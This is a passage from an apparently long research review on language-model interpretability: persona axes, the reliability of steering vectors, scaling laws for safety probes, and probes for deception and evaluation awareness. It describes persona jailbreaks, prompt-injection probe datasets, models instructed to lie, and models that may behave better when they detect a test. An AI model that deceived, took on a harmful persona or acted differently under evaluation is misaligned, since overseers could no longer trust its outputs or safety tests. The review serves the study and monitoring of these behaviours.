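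The argument is strongest against the idea that fine-tuning switches the whole model to a new character. Wang and colleagues make the weaker claim that fine-tuning strengthens some features. If it strengthened a persona mostly in contexts that resemble the training data, misalignment would still decrease as contexts became less like that data. Li and colleagues' results do suggest that any account of emergent misalignment has to specify the training data as well as the model.

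### The Assistant Axis

The studies above start from a fault in a model and look for its cause. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the range of characters a model can play, and examines where its usual helpful persona sits among them. It covers three open models from different developers: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers listed 275 roles, from reviewer and lawyer to bard, ghost and hive. For each role, they wrote five system prompts and paired each prompt with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. Another language model judged whether each answer showed full, partial or no role-play, and the researchers dropped the answers that showed none. For each role, they then averaged the middle-layer activations separately over the full and partial role-play answers to get a vector for each type.

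They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary next most, and so on. The labels below are the researchers' interpretations of the roles at either end of each component, and they marked the labels for the third component as uncertain.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
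|---|---|---|---|
| Role vectors | 448 | 463 | 377 |
| Components needed for 70% of the variance | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| First component | role-playing to Assistant-like | role-playing to Assistant-like | role-playing to Assistant-like |
| Second component | informal to systematic | collective to individual | collective to individual |
| Third component | solitary to relational | empathetic to blunt | passionate to robotic |

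The three models have different coordinates, so Lu and colleagues could not compare the components directly. They measured each role's cosine similarity with a component in each model, then correlated these similarities between models. For example, if reviewer, consultant, bard and ghost have similarities of 0.6, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.7 with the first component in one model, and 0.4, 0.5, −0.6 and −0.5 in another, the correlation is 0.97. For the real first components, the correlation exceeded 0.92 for every pair of models.

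The agreement weakens after the first component. On the second, which runs from swarms and hives to teenagers and procrastinators, Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.89, but neither correlated with Gemma above 0.61. On the third, the correlation between Qwen and Llama fell to 0.56, and both were nearly unrelated to Gemma. The number of components needed also varied almost fivefold. It rises with model size, but with only one model from each family, we can't tell whether size or family is responsible. Only one persona axis therefore replicates across the three models.

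The default Assistant lies close to one end of the first component. With the most extreme roles on each component placed at 0 and 1, the Assistant was 0.03 from the nearer end of the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of the next nine. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the mean activation of the default Assistant minus the mean activation of the fully played roles. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. They recommend this difference in means for repeating the work, because the first component in another model may not separate the Assistant from other characters.

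#### The axis in base models

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using text that the post-trained version had written. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the post-trained model, and the vectors for individual roles had similarities above 0.99.

This shows that the base model represents the differences between the characters when it processes their text, but not that it would organise characters it generated itself in the same way, since the post-trained model wrote every word. The first component might also partly track prose style, because a bard and a reviewer write very differently.

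Steering gives better evidence that the axis was already meaningful before post-training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the matching base models, and had them continue phrases such as "My job is to". Both base models more often described supportive and professional roles, such as therapist or consultant, and less often mentioned a religious or spiritual purpose. The effect on personality differed, with Gemma describing itself as less outgoing and less anxious, and Llama as less creative and curious. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training builds the Assistant mainly from helpful human characters that the base model already represents.

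#### What the axis controls

Steering along the axis also changed the post-trained models' behaviour in all three families. Lu and colleagues gave each model a professional role, such as lawyer or debugger, and asked who it was. Unsteered models usually identified themselves as an AI. When steered away from the Assistant, they more often claimed other identities. Qwen tended to invent a human life, with a birthplace and years of experience. Gemma tended to claim non-human identities, and Llama claimed human and non-human identities equally often. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote in a mystical, theatrical style.

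Steering in the other direction, towards the Assistant, made the models less vulnerable to jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time. The steered models often still answered, but redirected the request towards something harmless.

Nadaf's persona subspace partly overlaps with an assistant direction of this kind, with a mean cosine of 0.57 in Qwen2.5-14B. With the overlap excluded, removing the rest of the subspace during fine-tuning still kept misalignment at 0%. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to involve more than moving away from the Assistant. Similarly, Lu and colleagues found that the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gives more harmful answers as the demon.

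Models can also move along the axis without steering or jailbreaks. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, all three models stayed near the Assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing, and drifted away when the user was in emotional distress or pressed the model about its own consciousness. The content of the latest user message predicted where the next answer fell on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but barely predicted how far the model moved from its previous position.

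To limit this drift, Lu and colleagues set a floor τ on how far an activation h can fall along the axis v:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the activation's score along the axis is 2, the formula adds 3v, which raises the score to 5. An activation that scores 7 is unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, this adjustment cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no loss on four tests of ability. In both models, τ was set to the 25th percentile of the scores in the role-play data, but the best layers had to be found by trial and were 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. All three models in the study are dense transformers run without extended reasoning, and Lu and colleagues list mixture-of-experts and reasoning models as still to be tested.

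## Whether steering works on every input

Steering results are usually averaged over many prompts, which can hide anti-steerable inputs, where the vector has the opposite of its intended effect. These inputs matter to developers who want to steer a deployed model. They also matter when comparing two models, because a vector may have the same average effect in both but fail on different prompts.

### Measuring the effect of steering

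A common measure comes from Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour of interest. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Its preference for the behaviour is

m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

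At m = 0 the two answers are equally likely, and each increase of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the behaviour by about 2.7. Tan and colleagues added the steering vector with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, averaged m over the questions at each multiplier, and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the steerability score. If the average preference rises steadily from −1 to 2 over this range, the score is 1. A negative score means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour.

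The score can also describe a single input, and a dataset's score is the average over its inputs. Suppose ten inputs have effects of +3, +3, +2, +2, +1, +1, +1, −1, −1 and −2. The average is +0.9, but three inputs moved the wrong way, so the share of anti-steerable inputs is 30%. On the worst of them, the odds of the intended answer fell to about a seventh of their original value. A stronger vector would not help these inputs. If the effects grow in proportion, doubling the multiplier raises the average to +1.8 but pushes the worst input to −4.

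A model can still choose the intended option on an anti-steerable input, for example when steering lowers its preference for that option from 5 to 3.

### Forty behaviours in two models

Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat with 40 datasets, most of them model-written questions about personality and attitudes. They computed each vector as the difference between mean activations on the two answer options. For every behaviour, the effect of steering varied widely between inputs, and some inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that the vector pushed the model away from the behaviour. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable.

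The answer labels were part of the cause. The researchers had shuffled which option, A or B, showed the behaviour, so that the vector would not capture the difference between the two letters. The vectors still worked better when the behaviour had a particular letter, and that letter varied between datasets. Datasets with "Yes" and "No" answers had a similar bias, more often towards "Yes".

Shuffling which option matches the behaviour can hide this problem without removing it. If a vector has an effect of +2 when the behaviour is option A and −1 when it is option B, the average effect on a shuffled dataset is +0.5, even though half of the inputs are anti-steerable. These biases explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

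The two models largely agreed about which behaviours were easy to steer. The rank correlation between their scores across the datasets was 0.77, or 0.59 when the test prompts included instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset rather than the model. If so, steering will tend to succeed and fail on the same behaviours in different models.

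Two models are weak evidence for that conclusion. A rank correlation of 0.77 leaves about 40% of the variation in ranks unexplained, and 0.59 leaves about two thirds. Both models answered the same questions in the same format, so shared biases towards certain labels could account for some of the agreement. The correlations compare dataset averages, so they do not show that steering fails on the same inputs in both models.

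The added instructions were also used to test whether a vector still works when the prompt changes. Behaviours that were steerable with the original prompts were mostly steerable with the new ones, more consistently in Llama (a correlation of 0.89) than in Qwen (0.69). Vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts, although this relationship was weak. This is inconvenient because people usually want to steer a model towards something it would not otherwise do.

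### Predicting which behaviours will respond

If steerability depends on the dataset, the dataset's activations should indicate whether steering will work. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) looked for such signs in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 of these multiple-choice datasets. About a third of all inputs were anti-steerable, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

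They first tried to improve the vectors by changing the training prompts. Their seven prompt types differed in whether the answer was already filled in, whether an instruction came first, and whether the prompt included five worked examples. The vectors from all seven had a positive effect on average, and none clearly beat the others, although the cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. A dataset that was hard to steer with one prompt type was usually hard to steer with the rest.

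Two properties of the activations did predict success. One is how well the individual examples agree with their average. Each training question gives an activation difference between its two answers, and the steering vector is the mean of those differences. In two dimensions, for example, the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) give the steering vector (2, 0), and so do (2, 6) and (2, −6). But the differences in the first pair each have a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the vector, and those in the second pair only 0.32. In datasets with low similarity, the vector describes none of the examples well, and more inputs were anti-steerable.

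The other predictor is how far apart the two groups of activations are along the steering direction, relative to the spread within each group. In easily steered datasets, the groups did not overlap. Both checks need only the training activations, so a researcher can run them on a new model before steering it.

In a thesis on the same model and datasets, Braun argues that steering is unreliable because adding one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. The evidence is also consistent with problems in the datasets. Tan and colleagues point out that a dataset may be of poor quality, or may combine several behaviours that the model treats as separate. Either problem would scatter the differences, even if the model represented each behaviour along a straight line.

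Another result seems to contradict the second predictor. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, punctuation styles and impersonations of famous people, and had GPT-4.1 rate the open-ended answers. The separation between positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with how strongly the steered model showed the behaviour (r = −0.045).

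The two findings may not conflict, because they concern different quantities. Bas and Novak used the raw difference between the groups, whereas Braun and colleagues divided that difference by the spread. Groups that are 10 apart with a spread of 20 overlap much more than groups that are 2 apart with a spread of 1. Bas and Novak also scored the trait in the steered answers without subtracting the unsteered model's score. Their description of the separation is unclear, since it refers to activations in one place and to trait scores in another. The evidence for Braun and colleagues' predictor therefore still holds, but only for one model and one question format.

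### Three methods in up to 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the widest test of whether steering carries over between models. It tests three published methods on many more models than the few each was first shown on.

#### DoLa

DoLa is meant to make answers more factual by changing the model's output probabilities, without adding a vector. It converts the activations of an earlier layer into a provisional prediction of the next token, then favours tokens whose probability grew by the largest factor between that layer and the last. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, and between the two layers Sydney's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.45 and Canberra's from 0.05 to 0.40. Sydney's has grown by a factor of 1.5 and Canberra's by 8, so DoLa chooses Canberra.

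The original paper reported results only for the first generation of Llama. Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models from seven families and used the best settings they found for each. On TruthfulQA, the share of questions on which the model ranked the correct answer first rose in two models, from 26% to 32% in the original Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia 6.9B. It did not change in five models and fell in three, by as much as 5 points in Qwen 2 72B. On a second test, where the correct answer is the factual continuation of a news text, only the original Llama gained more than a point, and Pythia lost three points.

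Some of the original gain also came from the scoring. The first paper added up values that were not proper probabilities, which can favour answers because of their length. With the scoring corrected, Llama 7B's score on one TruthfulQA measure rose from 0.41 to 0.52, not 0.64.

DoLa assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually from layer to layer. But on TruthfulQA, Da Silva and colleagues found that correct and incorrect answers both had very low probabilities through most of the network, then rose sharply at the same layer. Comparison with an earlier layer then does little to identify the right answer. If that layer gave both cities a probability of 0.01, their growth factors would be 45 and 40, and Sydney would still score higher.

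#### Function vectors and task vectors

The other two methods try to replace the examples in a prompt. Given a few pairs such as "hot, cold" and "big, small", a model can continue the pattern with a new word. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the few attention heads that matter most for the task, and researchers add it to the activations at one layer. A task vector is the whole activation at one layer from a prompt with examples, and researchers substitute it for the activation in a prompt without them. Either way, the model should then do the task without examples.

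Da Silva and colleagues tested steering on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation, in up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They compared each steered model's accuracy with its accuracy when given five examples. The table shows the share of model–task pairs in which steering recovered at least the stated fraction of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | 50% recovered | 75% recovered | 90% recovered | 100% recovered |
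|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The second row makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers kept the best result for each task after searching many settings. For a model with 32 layers, they tried about 2,000 combinations of layer, strength and number of heads. Even so, in about a quarter of cases function vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy that five examples would give.

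Function vectors also rely on a small number of heads carrying the task information. This was roughly true for translation into English, but translation out of English needed more heads. In Mistral 7B, the vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Both methods also require every model to have at least one layer where the vector has an effect. Some models had no such layer, and among the rest the best layer varied widely between models and tasks.

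The researchers could not explain the differences. They compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes, activation functions and other design choices, and found no pattern. Training data might be responsible, but they had no models that differed only in their training data.

These results fit poorly with the idea that steerability is a property of the dataset. For function vectors, the only pattern across models was that translation out of English often worked badly. The methods and tasks differ from those of Tan and colleagues, so both findings could be right. But a correlation between two models is much weaker evidence than a failure to find a pattern in 36. I would test a few behaviours in any two models before using one's steerability ranking to predict the other's.

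### Steering compared with prompting

Prompting is the natural baseline for steering, because anyone who can steer a model can also prompt it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The researchers trained the steering methods on 144 examples per concept, then asked the steered model to follow ordinary instructions while bringing in the concept. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero.

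Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method could detect the concept in text. The table gives averages over both models.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
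| SAE feature, chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for reading a concept but among the worst for steering it. Choosing the SAE feature that detected the concept best greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. These results show in behaviour the gap between reading and steering that Sadeghi and Becker measured as an angle.

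The score for the difference in means looks very low for a method that works so well on refusal. The choice of concepts may explain much of this. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic labels of SAE features, which they say lean towards particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of concepts can matter. This benchmark sets targets at three levels of detail. A broad target might be to express autonomy, a narrower one to describe choices as self-directed, and an exact one to include the word "self-authored". It scores answers from 0 to 4, again with a harmonic mean. The figures below average the results for personality, sentiment and language style.

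| Model | Instruction, broad target | Difference in means, broad target | Instruction, exact target | Difference in means, exact target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.96 | 3.00 | 3.12 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.75 | 2.69 | 3.11 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.85 | 2.68 | 2.72 | 0.16 |

The difference-in-means vector did about as well as a plain instruction on broad targets in all three families, but on exact wording it hardly beat the unsteered models, which scored about 0.07. A vector trained on pairs of matching and non-matching answers did better on exact wording, scoring 1.9 in Gemma and 1.0 in the other two families, but still fell well short of the instruction. These limits of steering were more consistent across model families than most of its successes have been.

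Bas and Novak found that the success of steering also depended on the kind of behaviour. On their scale of 0 to 100, steering did slightly better than prompting the same model for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and for misaligned behaviour such as deception (71.3 against 69.4), but much worse for public figures (51.4 against 89.1). They suggest that steering can strengthen a tendency but cannot supply knowledge. Since prompting worked for public figures, however, the knowledge was already in the model, and the vector apparently failed to activate it.

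Steered answers were also less relevant than prompted ones, with an average relevance of 44.0 compared with about 80, and their coherence fell by almost half. These averages cover all trials, so they may include steering strengths that nobody would choose in practice.

### Whether better settings repair the failures

Defenders of steering reply that the tests used poor settings. In *Steering LLMs?*, the most direct reply to AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) blame the labels on the SAE features. They relabelled features in Gemma-2-9B by matching each feature's activity to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept the 50 best matches on each forum. With these labels, steering still trailed prompting but scored close to the LoRA baseline on several forums.

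The improvement is real, but the two tests were different. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues started with a concept and tested whether the method could produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen started with the features and kept those that had a clear label and some sign of influence on the output. Their result shows that some SAE features steer well towards what their labels describe, but a developer who needs a particular concept may not find a feature for it.

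They also chose a separate strength for each feature, whereas they say AxBench used one strength for all. But Wu and colleagues' AxBench paper describes choosing the best strength for each concept, so the gain more likely came from the labels and the selection of features.

Strength does matter in general. Bas and Novak found that a behaviour usually becomes more pronounced as the strength rises, then less so as the text breaks down, while relevance and coherence decline throughout. The peak comes at a different strength for different kinds of behaviour, so a single setting will understate the effect on some of them. The steerability score cannot show where the peak lies, because it fits a straight line over a narrow range of strengths. But tuning has limits. The search by Da Silva and colleagues increased the share of cases in which function vectors recovered 90% of the five-example accuracy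 from 20% to 52%, and even after it, 48% of cases were below that mark.

*Where to Steer* (2026) proposes predicting the best layer for each input. Tan and colleagues used one layer per model after finding that the best layer was very similar across their datasets. That finding concerns averages, though, and the best layer could still differ between inputs within a dataset. Predicting the layer addresses variation between inputs more directly than any choice of strength for a whole dataset, but developers would have to train and check a new predictor for each model.

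More data helps up to a point. For one of their personas, a vegan, Bas and Novak found that vectors computed from more examples could be applied at greater strength before the answers deteriorated. Braun and colleagues found that vectors from 5 to 30 examples varied a great deal from sample to sample, whereas vectors from 200 to 500 examples were nearly identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. They trained their main vectors on 250 examples, and about a third of inputs were still anti-steerable, so those failures must have a cause other than too little data.

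Jørgensen and Hansen also object that comparing steering with prompting is unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That is a reasonable defence of steering as a research tool, and they accept that prompting is better for most practical uses. A positive average effect is some evidence that a direction causes a behaviour. But a large share of anti-steerable inputs weakens the stronger claim that the direction is the model's representation of the behaviour, because something else determines which way the answer moves on those inputs.

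## How probe accuracy changes with model size

Model size ought to help developers predict how well a monitoring probe will work when they retrain it for a new model. Bao and colleagues found that truth probes passed on more topics in larger Llama models, but they tested only four sizes, too few to fit a curve. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and found that accuracy improves with size along a smooth curve. Other studies of probes on models of increasing size found no such curve, mostly because they measured something different.

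Wu and Wei measured probe error, defined as E = 1 − AUROC, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfect.

### Why public datasets were too easy

Measuring how accuracy grows requires a task that small models do badly on with few labels and that still leaves room to improve with a million. Wu and Wei tried 26 publicly available safety datasets, but none met this requirement. On the 14 where they could run a classifier based only on which words appear, it reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. On half of those 14, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached at least 0.90 with only 32 labelled examples. None of the datasets had enough data to extend the curve beyond about 32,000 labels.

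They therefore built six datasets from minimal pairs, which are two examples that share all their text except the part that decides the label. In the truth dataset, for instance, one example states that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army and the other that he served in the United States Marine Corps. The other datasets work as follows:

- Sycophancy: a user makes a true or a false claim, and the assistant agrees with it in the same words either way.
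- Policy violation: the same content appears with a rule it breaks or with a rule it doesn't.
- General harm: a harmful request appears beside a harmless one that keeps most of its words, such as a question about printing banknotes and one about printing stage money.
- Jailbreak and prompt injection: the requests from the harm dataset appear inside a jailbreak template, or inside a document or tool output that an AI agent reads.

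Each dataset has up to a million training examples and a separate test set of 36,000.

Wu and Wei compared two kinds of probe. The last-token probe is a logistic regression on one token's activation at one layer. The all-layer probe, which they call CC++, takes activations from every layer at every token and uses the highest smoothed score in the text. In Qwen2.5-7B, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has about 100,000.

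### The effect of size and the effect of labels

With a million labels, the error of the all-layer probe on the truth dataset fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the largest. The seven sizes lie close to a power law, with N the number of parameters in billions:

E(N) = A · N^(−α), with A = 0.15 and α = 0.22

A is the error expected at one billion parameters, and α sets how fast the error falls. Doubling the size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), which is 0.86. Halving the error would take a model about 25 times larger.

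E(N) is the floor, the lowest error a model of that size can reach with plenty of labels. To describe what happens with fewer, Wu and Wei started from the error of a probe that guesses, 0.5. As the number of labels D grows, the error falls from 0.5 towards the floor. They modelled the share of that distance still left to cover as D₀/(D + D₀), where D₀ is the number of labels that covers half of it. The 0.5-billion-parameter model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway and the 72-billion-parameter model only 240. Across the seven sizes, D₀ fell roughly as one over the square root of N, so they replaced it with B/√N and obtained

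E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N), with B = 3,400

For a 7-billion-parameter model and 10,000 labels, the error floor is 0.15 × 7^(−0.22) = 0.098. D√N is about 26,500, so the share of the gap between chance error (0.5) and the floor that remains is 3,400 / 29,900 = 0.114. The predicted error is 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.114 = 0.144, which is an AUROC of about 0.86. This share depends on the number of labels (D) and model size (N) only through D√N, so a model four times larger needs half as many labels to close the same share of the gap.

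The measured result was slightly worse. Qwen2.5-7B needed about 16,000 labels to reach an error of 0.15, and it had not reached 0.10 even with a million. The 3-billion-parameter model needed only 8,500 labels to reach 0.15. Over all 70 combinations of size and label count, the formula was typically off by 0.03 and at worst by 0.115. It describes the general trend well, but it isn't accurate to the second decimal place.

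The last-token probe follows similar laws, except that its error falls more gradually as labels are added, which takes one extra constant to describe. It does better than the all-layer probe with few labels and worse with many. From results on smaller models, Wu and Wei predicted that the two would cross at 9,300 labels for Qwen2.5-32B, and the measured crossing was at 9,100.

### The same curve with different constants

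The power law held in the other four families, but its steepness varied considerably. The table covers the all-layer probe on the truth dataset. I calculated the fourth column from the exponents Wu and Wei report.

| Family | Largest model ÷ smallest | Error multiplied by, per doubling | Growth in size needed to halve the floor | Labels to get halfway to the floor, at 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
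| Qwen3.5 | 12 | 0.76 | 5.5 times | 140 |
| Gemma-4 | 6.1 | 0.79 | 8 times | 440 |
| Qwen2.5 | 147 | 0.86 | 25 times | 1,200 |
| OLMo-3 | 4.4 | 0.89 | 54 times | 1,000 |
| Ministral-3 | 3.6 | 0.93 | about 780 times | 510 |

Some of these differences may be noise. OLMo-3 contributed only two sizes, and a straight line fits any two points exactly. To test how reliable a slope is, Wu and Wei refitted the law to short runs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes. Pairs of sizes gave exponents from −0.08 to 0.57, and in one pair error rose with size. The slope stabilised only when the largest model in the run was about ten times the size of the smallest. The shallow slopes of Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 fall within the range from short runs of Qwen2.5, so these families might not differ from Qwen2.5. The steep slopes of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 fall outside that range.

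Which company made a model doesn't explain the differences either. The same company makes Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5, yet at 8 billion parameters a probe on Qwen2.5 needs more than eight times as many labels as one on Qwen3.5 to get halfway to its floor.

Error fell with model size in all 30 combinations of task and model family, for both kinds of probe, but how much it fell also depended on the task. Within Qwen2.5, each doubling of size cut the error by 25% on the harm and sycophancy datasets but by only 11% on policy violation. On the harm dataset, probes on the largest model needed about 120 labels to reach an error of 0.10, while probes on the smallest needed 560,000.

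The square root is the least certain part of the label law. When Wu and Wei fitted a separate exponent for each family instead of using 1/2, the exponents on the truth dataset ranged from 0.11 for Ministral-3 to 0.64 for Qwen3.5. A single exponent fitted to all five families was 0.47 and no more accurate than 1/2, so they kept the square root, which is a reasonable average across families that differ.

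### Predicting the next model up

Wu and Wei tested whether the law predicts the error of models it was not fitted to. They fitted it to the three or more smallest sizes in a family and predicted the error at the next size, using six tasks and the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families. With the most labels available, the prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of the 72 cases and within 0.05 in 97%.

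Neighbouring model sizes usually have similar errors, so those figures need a baseline. The simplest is to guess that the next model will do exactly as well as the last one. Wu and Wei compared the law with this guess, counting a prediction as correct if it was within 25% of the measured value. The law was correct in 72% of cases and the guess in 49%. The 72 predictions came from only 36 settings, so the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 39 percentage points. The law's advantage was clearer over longer jumps in size. When fitted on Qwen2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, it came within 0.02 of the measured error in 68% of predictions for the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models, compared with 23% for the simple guess.

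Predictions of the whole learning curve were less accurate than predictions of its end, with only 47% within 0.02. For this kind of result, the shape of the curve carries over to new families, but values taken from another family could be far off, so a developer needs at least three smaller models from the same family to estimate the constants.

The laws describe base models, but deployed monitors read post-trained ones. As a partial check, Wu and Wei tested the last-token probe on the truth dataset in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. The probe's error still fell with model size at about the same rate, but the laws fitted on the base models overestimated the error in all 56 measurements, by 0.084 on average. The overestimate is large, but it is on the safe side because the probe did better than predicted.

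The test data also closely resemble the training data, so the laws describe how well a probe does on new examples of a familiar kind. For truth, Wu and Wei held out whole relations, so a probe had to judge kinds of fact missing from its training set. But every statement was a short affirmative sentence made from a template, and none contained negation, on which many earlier truth probes failed. In the jailbreak dataset, the training and test requests differed but used the same pool of 261 wrappers.

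Probe accuracy may not rise smoothly with model size for every concept. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave Pythia models a list that pairs names with tasks, followed by filler text and a question about one of the names. They then trained a probe to read the right task from the activations. With six tasks in the list, guessing gives 17% accuracy. The probes were near that level in the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but reached 65% to 71% in those with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion. This looks like a step followed by a plateau. The smallest model in Wu and Wei's study has about half a billion parameters, so the study could have missed a step of this kind. However, plain accuracy can also make a gradual change look abrupt.

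### Deception probes in Gemma

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) studied four sizes of instruction-tuned Gemma 3. The models answered 1,000 factual questions under two system prompts, one for honest answers and one for deliberately false ones. Kumar trained a linear probe on the last token of each answer to detect the deceptive ones. Kumar also trained probes on deception in role-play, where the model lies in character, and on deception from MASK, a benchmark of cases where a model's answer contradicts what it appears to believe.

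Kumar then tested the question-answering probe on answers written in eight styles, such as pirate talk, formal academic prose and sarcasm. The table gives AUROCs.

| Training data → test data | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → questions | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Questions → same, in eight styles (average) | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |
| Questions → MASK | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
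| Role-play → MASK | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |

On data like its training data, the probe was almost perfect at every model size, so its accuracy showed no clear trend. When the style changed, its AUROC rose as models grew from 1 to 4 billion parameters, then fell to chance at 27 billion. Kumar attributes the fall to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the cues the probe had learned. The probe transferred inconsistently between kinds of deception, and several scores were far below 0.5.

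Kumar then added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The average AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 at 4 billion parameters and 0.983 at 27 billion. Kumar concludes that the decline with size came from narrow training data.

I think the choice of layer explains more of it. Kumar re-selected the layer for the second experiment, which moved the 27-billion-parameter model's probe from layer 27 to layer 34. There, a probe trained without any extra styles averaged 0.918 over all eight, up from 0.485. The equivalent average for the 4-billion-parameter model was 0.910, so in this experiment the ordinary probe was no less robust in the larger model. Varied training still raised the 27-billion-parameter model's score on unseen styles from 0.921 to 0.983, but most of the recovery occurred without it.

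Kumar could not have determined from the clean data which layer to use. When Kumar resampled the data to estimate the best layer in the largest model, the 95% interval ran from layer 9 to layer 61 of 62. If almost every layer scores close to 1, the choice among them is nearly arbitrary, but robustness can still depend on it. Wu and Wei had the same problem with public datasets, and here it affects the conclusion about model size.

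It is also doubtful that the probe detects deception. Between 29% and 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers were correct, because the model had failed to lie or had ignored the instruction. The probe flagged those answers as reliably as the real lies, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 at 4 billion parameters. A classifier that used only the text did little better than chance, so the probe was not relying on the wording of the answers. Kumar accepts that the probe detects that the model has received a deceptive prompt. That could still be useful for monitoring, but every result in the first two rows of the table may reflect how a model represents its instructions.

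### Evaluation awareness

Probes for evaluation awareness show the least consistent relationship between accuracy and model size. These probes test whether a model's activations distinguish test prompts from prompts in ordinary use. If the activations do distinguish them, the model could behave better when tested, which would make safety evaluations less trustworthy.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that probe performance followed a power law in model size across Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and GPT-OSS models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They built a difference-in-means probe for each layer from 203 short contrastive prompts and tested it on 400 prompts from a separate benchmark, the Situational Awareness Dataset. They measured performance as the distance of the best layer's AUROC from 0.5.

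There are three reasons to doubt that trend. The curve includes five sizes of Gemma 3 but only one or two from each other family, so much of it compares different developers' models. The researchers left Qwen out of the main analysis because its layer pattern looked anomalous, which they linked to reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training. Their appendix shows that Qwen did not follow the trend. They also picked the best layer using the same benchmark on which they reported the score, which slightly favours larger models because having more layers gives them more chances to score well by luck.

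Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the method with more sizes per family and included Qwen. Depth in the table is the position of the best layer, from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end. The last column gives each model's accuracy when Manek asked it directly whether each prompt was a test.

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
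|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
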